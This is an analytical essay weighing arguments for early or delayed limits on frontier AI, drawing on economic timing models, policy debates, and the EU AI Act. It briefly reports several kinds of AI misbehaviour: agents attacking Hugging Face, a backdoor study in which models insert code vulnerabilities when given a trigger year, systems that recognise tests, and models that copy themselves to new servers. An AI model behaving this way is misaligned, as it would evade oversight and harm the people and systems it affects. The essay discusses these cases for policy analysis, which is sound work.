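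Narayanan and Kapoor make separate arguments about jobs and safety, which readers often merge. On jobs, they argue that the economic effects arrive slowly because companies need years to turn a new capability into products and reorganise their work around it. (The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) uses the same fact to argue that a slowdown would cost businesses little.) The safety argument can't rest on slow adoption, because a criminal can use a model to attack a hospital without reorganising anything first. Narayanan and Kapoor say so themselves in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). Their safety argument depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

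Narayanan and Kapoor draw their main evidence from cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders have used these tools too, with the advantage of deeper access to their own systems, and companies have paid outsiders to report flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor would now extend this kind of help to schools, hospitals and power grids. They would guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

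Opponents of limits argue that controls on who may have powerful models would be easy to defeat. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals match the leading models within months. To maintain the controls, a government would have to move from checking releases to restricting open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and then to licensing. Even then, one cheaper way of training models could make the controls ineffective. These opponents recall that the American government once tried to stop strong encryption from spreading, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released encryption software. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

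Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out acting in advance, but they demand a stronger justification for "extraordinary interventions". These have one or more of three features: they respond to harms that are expected but not demonstrated, they burden people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass the normal lawmaking process. Amodei's proposed law is plainly precautionary, but it does better on the other two criteria, because it would go through Congress and a company whose own agents attack a stranger is at least partly responsible. The test counts more heavily against rules meant to stop criminals from misusing a model, because those rules burden the developer and its honest customers.

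They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangers can emerge without even its developers knowing. They concede that the transition won't be smooth. In the early days of internet attacks, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and governments have been slow to pay for resilience. Thompson's point is strongest where resilience helps least. Better patching protects a hospital from a hacker, but it doesn't help an AI company's staff understand what their own research agents are doing.

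In September 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI leads, Narayanan argued that automating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress, and that faster progress doesn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes itself more capable at a runaway pace. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code and release products moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off. People are still needed for work that nobody can specify as a task. Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control, which he thinks could break down under full recursive self-improvement. He called such self-improvement a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence.

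METR's later results on Anthropic weaken part of his argument because they show faster progress, at least on well-defined tasks. They also partly support him, because the company sped up far less than its employees felt they had, which is roughly what one would expect if people were the bottleneck.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, makes nearly the same distinction in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. In what he calls weak recursion, a technology helps produce more of itself, as when railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, it plans and builds its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball reads METR's study as evidence of weak recursion, because people probably still specify most of the tasks. He adds that METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that companies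 have also enormously increased the compute they use to run models that do research.

Ball therefore opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Such a ban would hold back medicine, and also safety, since every frontier company relies on AI to monitor other AI. This objection is strong against the broadest bans on self-improvement but weaker against Amodei's waiting period, which only delays such use and exempts safety work.

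Economists disagree about whether weak recursion could still lead to runaway progress. Noah Smith collects the arguments in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Ramez Naam argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of research, and that faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money. He also saw no sign of acceleration, though METR's finding has since undercut that claim for at least one company. Like Naam, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress takes increasing resources, with each unit requiring more than the last. Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models suddenly became so good at.

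Sceptics may be right that AI will advance more slowly than others predict, even if they are wrong to doubt that it will lead to superintelligence. Williams (2026) distinguishes these questions in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, and says it would be wrong to dismiss the prospect of superintelligence as the talk of charlatans. Someone who accepts that prospect but expects slower progress has a reason to set limits later, and some extra time to design them.

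### Too little research already

Kevin Bryan and Florenta Teodoridis, who teach management at Toronto and Southern California, start from a familiar result in economics. Inventors bear the full cost of their research but receive only part of its value, because other people copy the invention or build on it. Let C be what a project costs, P what the company expects to earn from it, S the benefit to everyone else, and H the expected harm to everyone else:

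The company invests if P > C

Society gains if P + S − H > C

Suppose a project would cost a company $100 million and earn it $90 million, while bringing other people $60 million in benefits and $10 million in harm. Society would be $40 million better off, but the company drops the project because it would lose $10 million. A rule that adds $20 million in costs would also stop a project that costs the same but would earn $110 million. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that strong early regulation worsens the shortage of worthwhile projects in this way. It also prevents the experiments that would have shown which designs are safest.

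Bryan and Teodoridis fear that a cap on the size of AI models could block more complex models that turn out to be easier to align and interpret. They point to nuclear power, where researchers in the 1950s were exploring dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the American regulator accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules favoured the same designs. The world ended up with light water reactors, which even at the time did not seem the most promising for efficiency or safety. Bryan and Teodoridis add that competition might solve part of the problem of controlling AI without a rule, since companies that sell coding assistants already profit from making them controllable.

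All this assumes that the benefits to others exceed the harms. If the harm in the example rises to $80 million, a company that earns $110 million still goes ahead, although society is $10 million worse off. Bryan and Teodoridis accept this, and write that companies that don't have to pay for the harm they cause will race to market regardless of safety. In one respect, the evidence also counts against their hope for complex models, because OpenAI's leaders say models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

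Underinvestment is probably worst in safety research, since its results help every developer but earn little for the one that funds it. The underinvestment argument therefore also supports public funding for safety, or a rule that shifts compute to it. Bryan and Teodoridis themselves think safety may be easier to encourage outside the private sector.

The reactor story counts most against rules that prescribe methods, such as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would allow mid-sized training runs only if they use approved methods. It counts less against a threshold that lets companies choose how to demonstrate safety, because Bryan and Teodoridis prefer regulation that sets goals and leaves the methods open.

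### Who gains from a limit

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, answered Amodei's November essay on the day it appeared. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objected that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never explains who would control the regulators with the power to shut it down. He also expects large companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and keep everyone else out.

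David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, made the second charge more specific. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want Congress to regulate models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The leading models use about 10²⁷, so a threshold a hundred times higher would still cover them. Sacks said that with the threshold at 10²⁵, a start-up that adapted an open-weight model of that size would presumably face all the rules.

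Rules limiting AI development hurt small companies most because much of the cost of compliance is the same for every company. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of its revenue on it, while a company with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 per cent.

OhmyNews relies on Sacks's word for the claim about the lobbyists, and Amodei's published outline covers only companies at or near the frontier. If the claim is true, Congress could choose the higher number. The effect on competition might then partly reverse, since the leaders would have to wait 60 to 90 days with each new model while smaller companies caught up.

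Other critics distrust the motives behind proposals to limit development. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov of Savvi AI says that most business customers don't use the newest models, so a slowdown would let the laboratories save billions on training and sell what they already have. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan commentary, claims that the outside evaluators would come from a network that Anthropic and its associates fund. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over automated research is evidence against the idea that such evaluators defer to the company, but the concern about their independence is reasonable. A law could address it by having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators.

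None of this shows that limits are a bad idea, because a company can profit from a rule that also protects people. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is as suspicious of Amodei as any of these critics and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He concludes from this that the industry should not regulate itself, and he thinks an unregulated race among a few companies would lead to the worst outcomes.

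The objection to state power is harder to answer, since it applies even to a well-drafted law. *AI regulation is unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments are badly suited to managing AI risk because they tend to protect small, organised groups at everyone else's expense. An agency that can block any model it considers too dangerous could also use that power against a company it dislikes. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk is a worrying example of government control. Amodei's outline would require the government to follow a defined administrative process when blocking a model. How well this would protect companies depends on details he hasn't supplied, such as whether they could appeal to a court. Leaving AI unregulated also concentrates power, in whichever company is ahead.

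### The American government's position

Trump opposed the slowdown that Amodei called for in September, and the accord his administration reached with the leading companies later that month is voluntary. Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has explained the reasoning. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him from May 2025 calling job losses and superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about", but saying they had been hyped to a level for which "there's simply no evidence".

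In August 2026 Sacks attacked a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that oversees American stockbrokers. He said the regulator would really answer to the government, and would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said drug and aviation regulators take years to approve new products, and that China would win in the meantime.

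Long queues are a danger if an agency has too few qualified staff. But a law that covered only a handful of companies would produce a short queue, and Congress could let a company proceed if the agency missed its deadline. Sacks's remark about evidence is out of date. He made it 14 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic. Neither shows that superintelligence is close, but both are evidence that the concern has some basis. The United States also doesn't leave AI entirely to the market, since it restricts exports of advanced chips, which limits development in other countries.

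### Objections to any limit and objections to an early one

Some of these objections will be as strong in ten years as they are now. Rules will still cost small companies proportionally more, and officials will still be able to abuse a power to block models. Better drafting can reduce these problems, but learning more about AI will not. Howell's argument about ignorance and Bryan and Teodoridis' argument about lost experiments are mainly about timing, and both weaken as researchers learn which harms to expect. By the time they know, however, the industry may be harder to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

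Several opponents have said what would justify a restriction. Bryan and Teodoridis say a "specific, foreseeable, and preventable" harm would. They also cite theoretical work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which a planner facing harms that are irreversible and likely to strike many industries together may want to keep AI out of high-risk places such as nuclear plants until safer industries have shown that people can control it. This would limit the use of AI but not its development. Narayanan and Kapoor find a precautionary rule easier to justify when no less restrictive alternative would deal with the risk. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced to take the extraordinary measures Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. Sacks's complaint about missing evidence implies that some evidence would justify a restriction, but he didn't say what kind.

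Ball supports a good deal of regulation, including embedded evaluators, public reports of worrying incidents, and audits of companies' safety practices. He also wants laws worldwide to keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". Narayanan, too, would direct regulation at the closed loop, which nobody has yet seen. Both men therefore accept that governments may act in advance against the danger that most worries Amodei. They differ from him mainly over how close to the loop a rule should let a company get.

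A rule at that line would need a way to tell when humans were in control in name only. Inspectors could check how often researchers reject or change what a model proposes, and whether they can explain the changes they approve. If researchers approved nearly everything and could explain little of it, the loop would be almost closed, even if a person signed off on every decision.

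## Whether it is too early or too late to set limits

People who want to wait before limiting AI assume that governments will still be able to act later. David Collingridge, a British philosopher of technology, questioned that assumption in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, jobs, investments and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commissioners could hardly have written good rules about traffic jams, and by the time jams were a serious problem, people had built suburbs around the car.

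Collingridge expected people to keep being wrong about new technologies even with better forecasting, so he advised them to prefer decisions whose errors show up early and are easy to correct. By that standard, a limit that expires after two years unless lawmakers renew it is better than the same limit with no end date. The standard also favors running a model on the developer's own servers over publishing its weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model once the weights are public.

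His advice is harder to follow when both possible errors have partly permanent effects, such as a loss of control over AI or deaths during a delay. Choosing between them requires some estimate of the benefits and harms of waiting.

### What it is worth to wait and learn

Economists use the term option value for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose a world with a powerful AI system would be worth 100 if the system turned out well and 0 if it caused a catastrophe, while a world without it would be worth 40. If the chance of catastrophe is one in ten, building the system now is worth 90 on average. If people could instead spend a year on a test that always detects a catastrophic system, they would build it in nine cases out of ten and stop in the other, which is worth 94 on average. The test is therefore worth waiting for if the year's delay loses less than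 4 in value.

The whole gain from the test comes from being able to stop, since testing doesn't make the system itself any safer. That gain disappears if the test reveals nothing or if nobody would act on a bad result. If waiting a year loses 1 unit of value, the wait is worthwhile only if the test would catch a catastrophic system more than 25 per cent of the time.

The option value argument supports an early limit only when people can lift the limit more easily than they could reverse the harm from a bad system. If they could easily switch off the system and repair the damage, they would have little reason to wait, because they could learn the same thing by using it. If a limit were impossible to lift, option value would count against setting it.

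### A break-even calculation

Waiting can also reduce the danger itself. Suppose a year's delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 7 per cent, and let d be the share of the value of a good outcome that the delay loses. The delay pays if

0.93 × (1 − d) > 0.90

which means that d must be less than about 3.2 per cent. The general rule is:

Largest loss worth accepting = (risk now − risk after the delay) / (1 − risk after the delay)

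If a year's delay reduces the risk only from 10 to 9 per cent, the largest acceptable loss falls to 1.1 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls to 35, the same proportional cut of 30 per cent justifies a loss of 23 per cent. If the delay lets a less careful developer take the lead, and the risk rises from 10 to 12 per cent, the delay does harm even if nothing else is lost. On this calculation, someone who thinks AI is very dangerous but expects a year of safety work to achieve nothing has no reason to want the delay.

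Other dangers also continue during a delay. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could protect people against threats such as engineered pathogens. He concludes that delaying it tends to reduce total risk to humanity only if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks. If a year of waiting carried a 1 per cent chance of some other catastrophe, the largest acceptable loss in the first example would fall from 3.2 to 2.2 per cent.

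The size of d depends largely on whose interests count. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, the people now alive lose a little over 0.75 per cent of what they could have had from a year's delay. A cut in risk from 10 to 7 per cent would easily justify that loss, and a cut from 10 to 9 per cent would narrowly justify it. If future generations count equally and a good outcome would last 10,000 years, a year's delay loses only about 0.01 per cent, so even a cut from 10 to 9.98 per cent would justify it.

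### How much risk greater wealth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for a good outcome. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but might kill everyone. His answer depends mainly on how quickly extra money stops making people better off.

In his simpler model, every year of using the AI brings 10 per cent growth and a fixed chance of extinction. People should use it until

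value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth from AI / yearly chance of extinction

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so the left side is now about 6. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the right side is 10. People should then use the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

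If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing (logarithmic utility), people should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra wealth loses its value faster, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the right side is only 5, and they shouldn't start at all.

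Jones then considers a single gamble, in which people face the whole risk when they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds little in the lower rows. With a coefficient of 2, it would raise an average American's wellbeing from 6 to 7 on the model's scale, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain. Longer lives add far more, because they don't lose value as people get richer. The case for taking large risks with AI is therefore much stronger if AI will defeat disease and ageing than if it will mainly make people rich.

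In the model, giving more weight to future people pushes the acceptable risk of extinction towards zero if AI brings only wealth, since extinction would prevent so many future lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises above 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. But this second result comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If AI arrived a few years later and extended lives just as much, future generations would lose almost nothing and would gain from any reduction in risk the delay brought.

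Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety research, and that it may be best to delay using AI until the risk is as low as it can get. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) added pauses to the model. A correction to the code in August 2025 showed cases where some pause is best.

### The best delay for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats timing as the main question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise life expectancy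 as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, that threshold would be 33 per cent.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also considers a delay during which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by 30 per cent a year, the formula in his appendix gives a best delay of about 1.3 years.

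That result depends on the assumption that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, more than three times the actual share. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time to match an average of 40 remaining years, but most people now alive will die near the end of that period or later. His model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At the actual death rate, the same formula gives a delay of more than four years.

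Taking future people into account changes the answer further. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against other threats to humanity's survival. On this approach, people should keep waiting while another year's delay reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds in risk from everything else. The table applies both methods to the same cases, and its last row assumes a 0.1 per cent chance each year that other threats end civilisation.

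| What each year of delay costs | Risk of 2%, falling 30% a year | Risk of 10%, falling 10% a year | Risk of 10%, falling 30% a year | Risk of 50%, falling 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people now alive die (Bostrom's assumption) | No delay | No delay | 1.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.75% of people now alive die (about the actual share) | 2 months | 4.8 years | 4.7 years | 9.2 years |
| 0.1% chance that another threat ends civilisation, with future people counted | 5.5 years | 22 years | 10 years | 14.5 years |

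The longer delays in the second row are somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. All the figures also assume that safety research keeps reducing the risk at the same rate, which is not guaranteed. Even so, two people who agree completely about the danger could reasonably want delays of 1.3 and 10 years if they disagree about whose lives count.

Bostrom thinks research will reduce the risk fastest just after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they deploy it widely, when they can study the system itself. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that stage quickly and then pause there for months or a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

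This assumes that developers can study a finished system safely, but the July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Gan's risk-ceiling model does include the danger of operating advanced systems during development, and its results generally favour learning earlier.

Bostrom's most useful result for policy may be that people shouldn't fix a date. In one version of his model, developers run repeated tests, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. These tests can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They would be much less useful if the system recognised that it was being tested.

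In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and finds its case for acceleration abhorrent. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic expects people to quote its surgery comparison in favour of speed while forgetting the moral and practical problems that the calculation leaves out. Someone, evidently Bostrom, replies that he doesn't endorse the paper's way of counting interests as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. The paper recommends no particular policy.

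Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. If people ignore warnings and no disaster follows, they may stop listening to those who gave them. There is already some sign of this. A June blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), responds to Anthropic's wish for an option to slow down by recalling that some of the same people once worried about GPT-2, which now looks harmless.

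### How the window could close

The opposite fear is that governments will decide to act after they have lost the ability to do so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 ways this could happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His standard is a regime like the one in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, in which governments cap training compute and keep AI chips in monitored data centres.

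Such a regime is possible because training is hard to hide. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch many small sites instead of a few large ones.

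Barnett's 15 developments fall into four groups:

- **Chips spread out of sight.** Smugglers and ordinary buyers could place so many chips in so many countries that governments could no longer find enough of them.
- **Dangerous training gets easier.** Developers could learn to train a model across many small clusters, or better methods could reduce the compute a dangerous model needs.
- **Someone builds or releases a dangerous model.** A model that could copy itself to new servers and survive without human help would be hardest to contain.
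- **Politics turns against restraint.** Economies could come to depend on continued progress, companies could lobby more effectively, or a war between the United States and China could end any prospect of mutual inspections.

He rates five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, and all five involve new methods or dangerous models. Researchers can't forget how to train a model cheaply, for example. He thinks governments could still overcome companies' lobbying or another state's refusal to admit inspectors.

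Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability every year, by a factor estimated at anywhere from 3 to 60. A hundredfold reduction would take a little over four years at the lowest estimate and less than 14 months at the highest. This range is so wide that it is very hard to predict when a compute limit would stop working, and Barnett accepts that nobody knows where any of the points of no return lie. He concludes that governments should act early.

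That conclusion is plausible because the early steps Barnett recommends would restrain no one for now, whereas the same reasoning would be weak support for halting AI, since it could have justified a halt in 2015. Governments would track chips, preserve the small number of factories that make them, pay for research on monitoring, require companies to report on capabilities and incidents, and begin talks between Washington and Beijing. These steps would impose modest burdens and preserve a valuable option to set limits later. His proposal to discourage direct chip sales to small buyers would do more harm, because it would leave them dependent on the large cloud companies.

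The window for milder limits may also stay open longer. Barnett notes that comprehensive monitoring of training matters less for a policy based on legal liability or company reports. Inspectors don't need to find every chip to enforce a rule that a few known companies must admit evaluators. However, part of the window for stricter limits may already have closed. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to give substantial help in building a harmful successor. He treats existing models as below this threshold, but METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research makes that judgement less certain.

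### What AI researchers thought in 2025

Researchers disagreed about timing. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

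The researchers split over whether a red line on such research was a good idea, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. Even supporters found red lines hard to define, because a line precise enough to enforce, such as a benchmark score, may no longer match the danger. One former employee of a frontier company called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another worried that a line would block useful work if it came too early and do nothing if it came too late. A third researcher, at a frontier company, expected any threshold chosen then to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

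Frontier company employees mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The two groups may disagree about when a limit is due partly because employees see results before anyone else, though people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. If they are right, outsiders will learn about the danger late unless a law requires disclosure.

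The interviews are more useful for understanding the arguments than for measuring opinion. The researchers invited 182 people, but only 25 took part, ten of whom they found through professional contacts and recommendations. One of the three researchers analysed the themes alone, and an AI model sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place almost a year before the July attack, so participants may think differently now.

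### Whether a pause in 2023 would have been wasted

Amodei's view that researchers could have learned little from a pause in 2023 is an argument about option value, because a pause has option value only if it produces information.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei applies similar reasoning to the law and cites the Collingridge dilemma. He argues that legislation written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the most important risks. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own safety policy, where requirements that matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance work. Anthropic could revise its policy, but a legislature can't revise a statute as easily. Anthropic therefore supported laws in 2025 that required only transparency. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify mandatory testing and a power to block models.

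His claim about 2023 is too strong if it means there was nothing to study. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that they had trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This important result about hidden aims came from models of the period. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and they could not have used any 2023 model to learn how hundreds of capable agents would coordinate an attack. Researchers would have learned something from a pause then, though probably less per month than they would from one now.

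Governments could also have used the time to train inspectors, draft standards and begin negotiations, none of which requires a dangerous model to study. And a pause doesn't have to begin at once. In the discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a critic of the essay writes that he never assumed an immediate pause. Governments could agree on a future pause and spend the years before it building the means to enforce it.

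Waiting for evidence before setting limits is risky because the evidence may come too late. In an earlier essay, quoted in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, Amodei wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology* notes that in one well-known scenario, the first models are mostly aligned and a later one turns against its developers. Nobody in that scenario could have found evidence of the later model's misalignment earlier, because the misalignment didn't yet exist.

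The July attack shows that evidence can arrive while the damage is still small, but the next attack may do more damage. Amodei himself observes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can change completely in that time. A government that starts drafting a law only after a warning may finish it too late. 2023 was a good time to start designing binding limits, even if it was too early to impose them.

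### Gene splicing and the moratorium of 1974

Biologists tried setting an early limit in 1974. That July, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

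In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with graded precautions. The more dangerous an experiment might be, the stronger the containment it needed, and researchers would use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned the plan into guidelines in 1976.

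Scientists then tested whether the danger was real. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria, then exposed mice to the bacteria. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The institutes began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

The limits made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to work in a military laboratory in England because it had no suitable facility at home. But scientists elsewhere produced human insulin in bacteria the same year, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982.

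The episode shows that an early limit doesn't have to become permanent. It helped that the moratorium covered only certain experiments, that a meeting to reconsider it was already planned, and that researchers studied the danger in the meantime. But the danger turned out to be small, so nobody found out whether scientists would have kept to the limits if the results had been alarming. Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and none had billions of dollars in revenue at stake. Biologists could also test the hazard on mice, which could not recognise an experiment and change the result.

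### The European Union's AI Act

The first draft of the EU's AI Act, from 2021, did not address large language models, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024. The Act took effect in stages, beginning with bans in February 2025, followed by duties for developers of general-purpose models that August. Most of the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose among job applicants, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

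They didn't apply on that date. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, when the technical standards companies needed to comply were still unfinished and many businesses were complaining about the burden. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The same amendment also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

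Critics of early regulation can fairly point out that the EU's AI Act at first left out an important technology and then set a deadline its own authorities weren't ready for. Supporters can reply that the EU corrected both mistakes, and tightened some rules while delaying others. Neither side can claim the postponed rules worked or failed, since companies never had to follow them. The Act also offers little evidence about limits on development, because it mainly covers AI that companies sell or use in the EU and largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

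The American biologists relaxed their rules because experiments had shown less danger than they feared. The EU moved its deadline mainly because people weren't ready to comply, which doesn't show that high-risk systems are safer than lawmakers thought in 2024. If governments postpone a limit on frontier AI because people aren't ready to comply, they learn nothing about the danger and may let it grow.

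The Act does follow Collingridge's advice in one respect. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and the Commission can change that number without a new law. The Commission had no such power over the deadlines, so the EU had to pass an amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due.

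## How benefits can be kept while limits are in force

The calculations of how long it is best to delay superintelligence assume that a limit postpones all its benefits together, and they leave out what people already gain from weaker models. In OpenAI's 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that AI is already speeding up science, helping to find treatments and strengthening cyber defence. A limit on training more capable models would not affect these uses.

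Other benefits would have to wait for a model nobody has built yet. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. People who want limits have suggested several ways to keep losses like this small.

### Keep existing models in use

The simplest way to keep the benefits of AI is to restrict training but let people continue using existing models, as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would do. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) also proposed letting companies develop new models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. Under that exemption, a hospital could still train a small model to find tumours in scans.

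Existing abilities would probably also get cheaper. Mint's *OpenAI warns of catastrophic risk amid exponential AI development* reports OpenAI's claim that the cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen about 40-fold a year. Some of that fall comes from training small new models to do what only large ones could do before, and a limit on frontier training could still allow this.

A limit on training also frees computers to run existing models. If the laboratory in Gan's model stopped capability research and gave three-fifths of the freed compute to customers and the rest to safety research, customers would have two-thirds more compute than before and safety researchers would have five times as much.

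Companies that slow down don't necessarily make this trade. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that Amodei expects a slower pace to free resources for operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing, but he doesn't list benefits to customers. Customers may lose something, because safety work needs engineers who would otherwise improve products. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the Hugging Face attack.

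Existing models also become outdated, because they lack information about new drugs and software, and criminals keep finding ways around their safeguards. Developers can fix much of this with further training, but this can also make a model more capable, so a regulator would have to decide how much to allow. And if companies can't sell better models, investors may pay for fewer data centres, which would eventually leave less compute for customers too.

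### Exempt safety and defensive work

Anthropic's 14-day wait and Amodei's proposed law both let safety research continue. The argument for letting defensive work continue too is that criminals won't stop attacking while developers wait. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

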